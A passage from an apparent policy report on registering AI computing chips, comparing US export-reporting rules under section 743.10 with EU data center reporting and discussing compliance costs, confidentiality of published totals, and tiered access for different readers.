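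At an assumed $100 an hour, each company would spend about $33,000 a year on reporting. A cluster at the proposal's threshold of about 100,000 H100s would cost $4 billion at $40,000 a chip, so a year of reporting would add less than 0.001% to the price. But the bureau's estimate was for a summary of each cluster, and a list of serial numbers would take longer to prepare the first time, particularly for older chips that a company had bought through several subsidiaries.

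### What section 743.10 requires each month

Section 743.10 of the US export regulations, part of the November 2026 rule, requires reports on license-free shipments to American companies in Malaysia and the other four listed countries. Morrison Foerster and Greenberg Traurig both say that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file. The left column of this table combines the lists of required information from National Law Review and Greenberg Traurig.

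| In the monthly report | What a registry would still need |
|---|---|
| Each party and its role, the headquarters of parent companies, and the ultimate parents of the recipient and end user | Later changes in who owns those companies |
| The ultimate destination, and any end users other than the main recipient | The building where the chips are installed, and later moves between the holder's own buildings |
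| The product's name, product code and export classification | Serial numbers |
| TPP and quantity | Chips that were there before the rule, and chips scrapped since |
| Date of the export, re-export or transfer | Date of installation |

Reports are due by the first business day of the following month. An exporter that shipped chips on Monday 30 November 2026 had until Tuesday 1 December to report them, while one that ships at the start of a month has about four weeks. Sellers cannot trace a chain of parent companies overnight, so they will have to collect ownership information before they ship.

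The reports also cover only part of each country's supply. Chips for a Malaysian company need a license, so the details of those shipments go into the bureau's license files. To estimate Malaysia's total, an American official would have to combine the monthly reports with the license files, find out about chips delivered before 19 November, and subtract chips that had left the country or stopped working. The monthly reports would not show when a company had scrapped a chip.

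Commerce could close some of these gaps cheaply. Sellers usually know the serial numbers of the servers they ship, and the manufacturer can match those numbers to the chips inside, so an exporter could attach a list to its existing report. Later moves are harder to cover because the exporter may have no further contact with the chips. The American company that received the chips would have to report their location, perhaps once a year.

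### The European Union's data center reports

The EU already has a compulsory register of data centers, although it created the register to save energy. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 applies to data centers whose installed computing equipment needs more than 500 kilowatts, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from EUDCA, the European data center industry's association. Operators report to a European database, or to a national platform if their country requires it. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024. Later reports are due every 15 May and cover the previous calendar year.

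The Irish government's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* places the reporting duty on the data center's operator. The directive's list of information includes each data center's name, owner, operators, opening date and municipality. The scheme is therefore indexed by location, with owner and operator as fields.

However, this owner is the data center's owner, who may not own the chips. If the Texas data center described earlier were in Europe, a report could name Core Scientific and CoreWeave without mentioning the subsidiary that bought the accelerators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) also requires operators to report their energy use, equipment capacity and data traffic, but not how many accelerators they have.

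The European threshold is much lower than Singapore's 3 megawatts. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of about 1,000 H100s per megawatt, it is equivalent to about 500 H100s, so a site with the 758 H100s that pass the American remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP would have to report. A site with newer chips could pass the American threshold while using too little power to have to report. According to National Law Review, 223 of Nvidia's B300s exceed 12 million TPP. They would fit in 28 servers, which would need roughly 420 kilowatts at about 15 kilowatts each. A government that copied the European threshold for export control would have to lower it as chips became more efficient, or set it in TPP.

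Early compliance was poor in at least one country. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, found 80 reported facilities in the Netherlands after the country's deadline of 15 July 2024. That was 63% of the 128 data centers counted by the Dutch Data Center Association and 27% of the 296 counted by Cloudscene, a commercial directory. Neither figure is a true compliance rate, because some of the missing sites may have been too small to be required to report. Only three of the 80 were enterprise data centers, which companies run for their own use. Other companies with such centers may not have thought of themselves as data center operators, and a chip registry would have to reach many firms in the same position.

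Operators also had to prepare their first reports while officials were still working out the details. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions on the European database on data centres* (2024) was at version 0.2 in October, the month after the first European deadline. Germany postponed its own first deadline by three months because the Commission's regulation was late, according to *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres* (2024) by the law firm CMS. CMS also asked whether German operators would have to file separately under national and EU law, or whether one declaration could supply both databases.

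The directive requires operators to publish information about their sites but lets them withhold trade secrets, and it exempts data centers used only for defense or civil protection. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The Netherlands published the reports it received, so Uptime could compare them with other lists. The European Commission (2026) has since drafted a regulation that would rate data centers' sustainability. If ratings affect customers' choices, operators will have more to gain from reporting flattering figures, so officials will need to check them more carefully.

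### Objections to reporting and to export limits

Many of the chip industry's complaints about recent American rules concern limits on sales. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced and has now repealed. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials had rushed the rule out without proper consultation and that it could hand foreign markets to competitors. A compute registry would not in itself stop any sale, but the complaint about consultation could apply to it too, as the late European rules show.

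The association's later objection, that tracking technology is untested, concerns location verification. A government could run a registry on declarations and inspections without requiring new technology in the chips. The Brazilian software association complained that local firms would be worse off than American subsidiaries. That complaint is about who needs a license, and in that case the reporting duty applies to shipments to the favored companies.

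Holland & Knight call the November 2026 rule "a significant new compliance burden" on chip designers, exporters, data center operators and cloud providers, among others. Much of the work comes from screening customers and deciding whether a license is needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say operators will need a reliable way to measure total TPP across their customers, and may have to amend contracts to learn what those customers use the computing power for. A user index would require similar work, but an owner or location index would avoid most of it because a company can count its chips without asking what its customers are computing.

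Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting in particular on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how the bureau adds linked sites together. Both determine who needs a license but don't affect what the monthly report contains.

The stronger objections to reporting itself concern duplication and secrecy. If Malaysia, Singapore and the United States each required a different file format, or one of them counted servers instead of chips, a Singapore company with chips in Johor would have to prepare three lists and explain the differences. Governments that already shared identifiers could avoid this by also agreeing on one format.

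### What a published or stolen list could reveal

A list of data centers would tell attackers little about the largest ones, which are already easy to spot. A detailed registry would add the type and number of chips in each building, and any tenant names that the landlord had promised to keep secret. A thief could use it to find small, lightly guarded rooms with valuable servers, and a saboteur could see which of several similar buildings held most of a company's chips.

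The harm from a leak also depends on how the registry is indexed. A stolen owner list would show competitors how many chips each company had, but not where they were. A thief with a site list could locate the chips but might not know who owned them. A linked registry contains both, which makes it the most useful to officials and to anyone who steals it. Officials could reduce the danger by storing street addresses separately from owners' names, with different passwords and staff, and joining the two only for a particular inquiry. However, this would slow the routine comparisons that make a linked registry worth having.

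Disclosing dates, as well as totals, can harm a company commercially. If an AI developer registered 40,000 new chips in March and 30,000 of them were still in storage in September, a rival could infer that a new data center was late. CoreWeave redacted site names from its public loan documents, which suggests that companies consider details of their building plans worth hiding.

Publishing only totals does not always protect individual companies. In the earlier example, Company A has 6,000 chips at site X and Company B has 3,000. If the government published the site's total of 9,000, A could subtract its own chips and learn how many B has. Statistical offices therefore often refuse to publish totals with fewer than three contributors.

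Three contributors may still be too few if one is much larger than the others. The US Census Bureau has used a test called the p-percent rule, under which officials withhold a total if:

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p% × largest contribution

If three companies in a region have 10,000, 3,000 and 500 accelerators, the region's total is 13,500. The company with 3,000 can subtract its own accelerators from the total and conclude that the largest company has at most 10,500, which is 5% too high. Under the p% rule with p set at 10, officials would withhold the total or combine the region with another, because the third company's 500 accelerators are fewer than 10% of the largest company's 10,000.

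A few companies control most of the world's AI computing power, so many regional totals would probably fail this test. National totals would be safer in countries with several large holders. Publishing them once a year, after a delay of some months, would also reveal less about any company's latest purchases than monthly figures.

### Different access for different readers

Few of the people who use a registry need to see all of it. A government could divide access roughly like this:

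| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Public | Names and municipalities of registered sites, and yearly national chip totals |
| Grid planners | Each site's power demand |
| Customs officers | The registered holder of a chip whose serial number they have |
| Buyers of used chips | Whether a particular chip is listed as stolen or missing |
| Export-control officials | Owners, sites and ultimate parents |
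| Other governments | Answers about particular chips or companies |

Customs officers could search for one serial number at a time, with a record of every search. An officer who opened a crate of H100s could find their last registered holder, but could not easily copy the whole register. The Malaysian trade minister's offer to tell American officials which data center was using particular chips would fit the last row, because Malaysia could answer without handing over its register.

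Companies should also be able to ask for extra secrecy, but officials need a way to keep them from marking everything confidential. When companies comment on the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires them to identify any confidential information, explain the legal basis for withholding it and supply a version that the bureau can publish. A registry could use the same procedure and automatically treat some fields, such as street addresses and tenants' names, as confidential.

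Too much secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. Uptime could see that the Dutch list was short because it could count the published reports. Local journalists or researchers could similarly notice that a large data center was missing from a public chip registry, and they would need only each site's name and municipality to do so. Most of them couldn't check the exact number of chips, so publishing it would be of little use to them.

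The European exemption for defense and civil protection avoids revealing military sites, but a similar exemption would leave a large gap in a treaty that limited computing power. Governments could instead list military sites in a separate part of the registry and let a few approved inspectors see it, as the United States and Russia did with data on their missiles.

### Small cloud providers and universities

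Large companies would file most of the reports but pay the least per chip. Suppose a university has 64 H100s, and somebody spends 20 hours a year reading the rules, checking the list and filing. At $100 an hour, that costs $2,000, or about $31 a chip. At the same rate, the 333 hours in the bureau's 2024 estimate would cost a company with 100,000 chips $33,300, or about 33 cents a chip. The university would pay over 90 times as much per chip, although $31 is still less than 0.1% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator.

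Under an owner index, a university is probably one legal owner, so an administrator would have to find out what the physics department, the medical school and every other research group had bought. Under a location index with a threshold of 500 kilowatts, most of the university's machine rooms would be too small to register. Under the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, the cluster of 64 would have to register with either index if all eight servers were in one room.

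A small cloud provider often depends on other companies for its records. If it owns 1,000 chips in three rented halls, an owner index would require it to report only when it bought or sold chips. Under a location index, the three landlords would file, but each would ask the provider for a list of chips and might pass on the cost in the rent. If an investment company owned the chips and leased them to the provider, the investment company would file under an owner index but would have to get the serial numbers from the provider, so the provider would do much of the work under either index. In a linked registry, a company that owns its chips and runs its own building could report both owner and site in one file, so it would save little by reporting to an owner index alone.

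Export licensing can burden small buyers far more than reporting does. According to National Law Review, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, enough for about 1,700 H100s. The bureau has removed that allowance. A Malaysian university that wanted eight H100s would ordinarily need a license under the November rule. A long wait for the license could delay a research project by months, whereas reporting the chips after they arrived would take an afternoon.

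Governments could spare small holders most of the paperwork by relying on sellers, which already keep sales records and have far more staff to handle reporting. When a university buys chips, for example, the seller would report the purchase with the serial numbers, and the university would confirm delivery. If its holdings were below a size threshold, the university would not have to file again until it sold or discarded the chips. Officials would have no recent confirmation that the chips were still at the university, but they would know which university to ask if one was found in a smuggled shipment.
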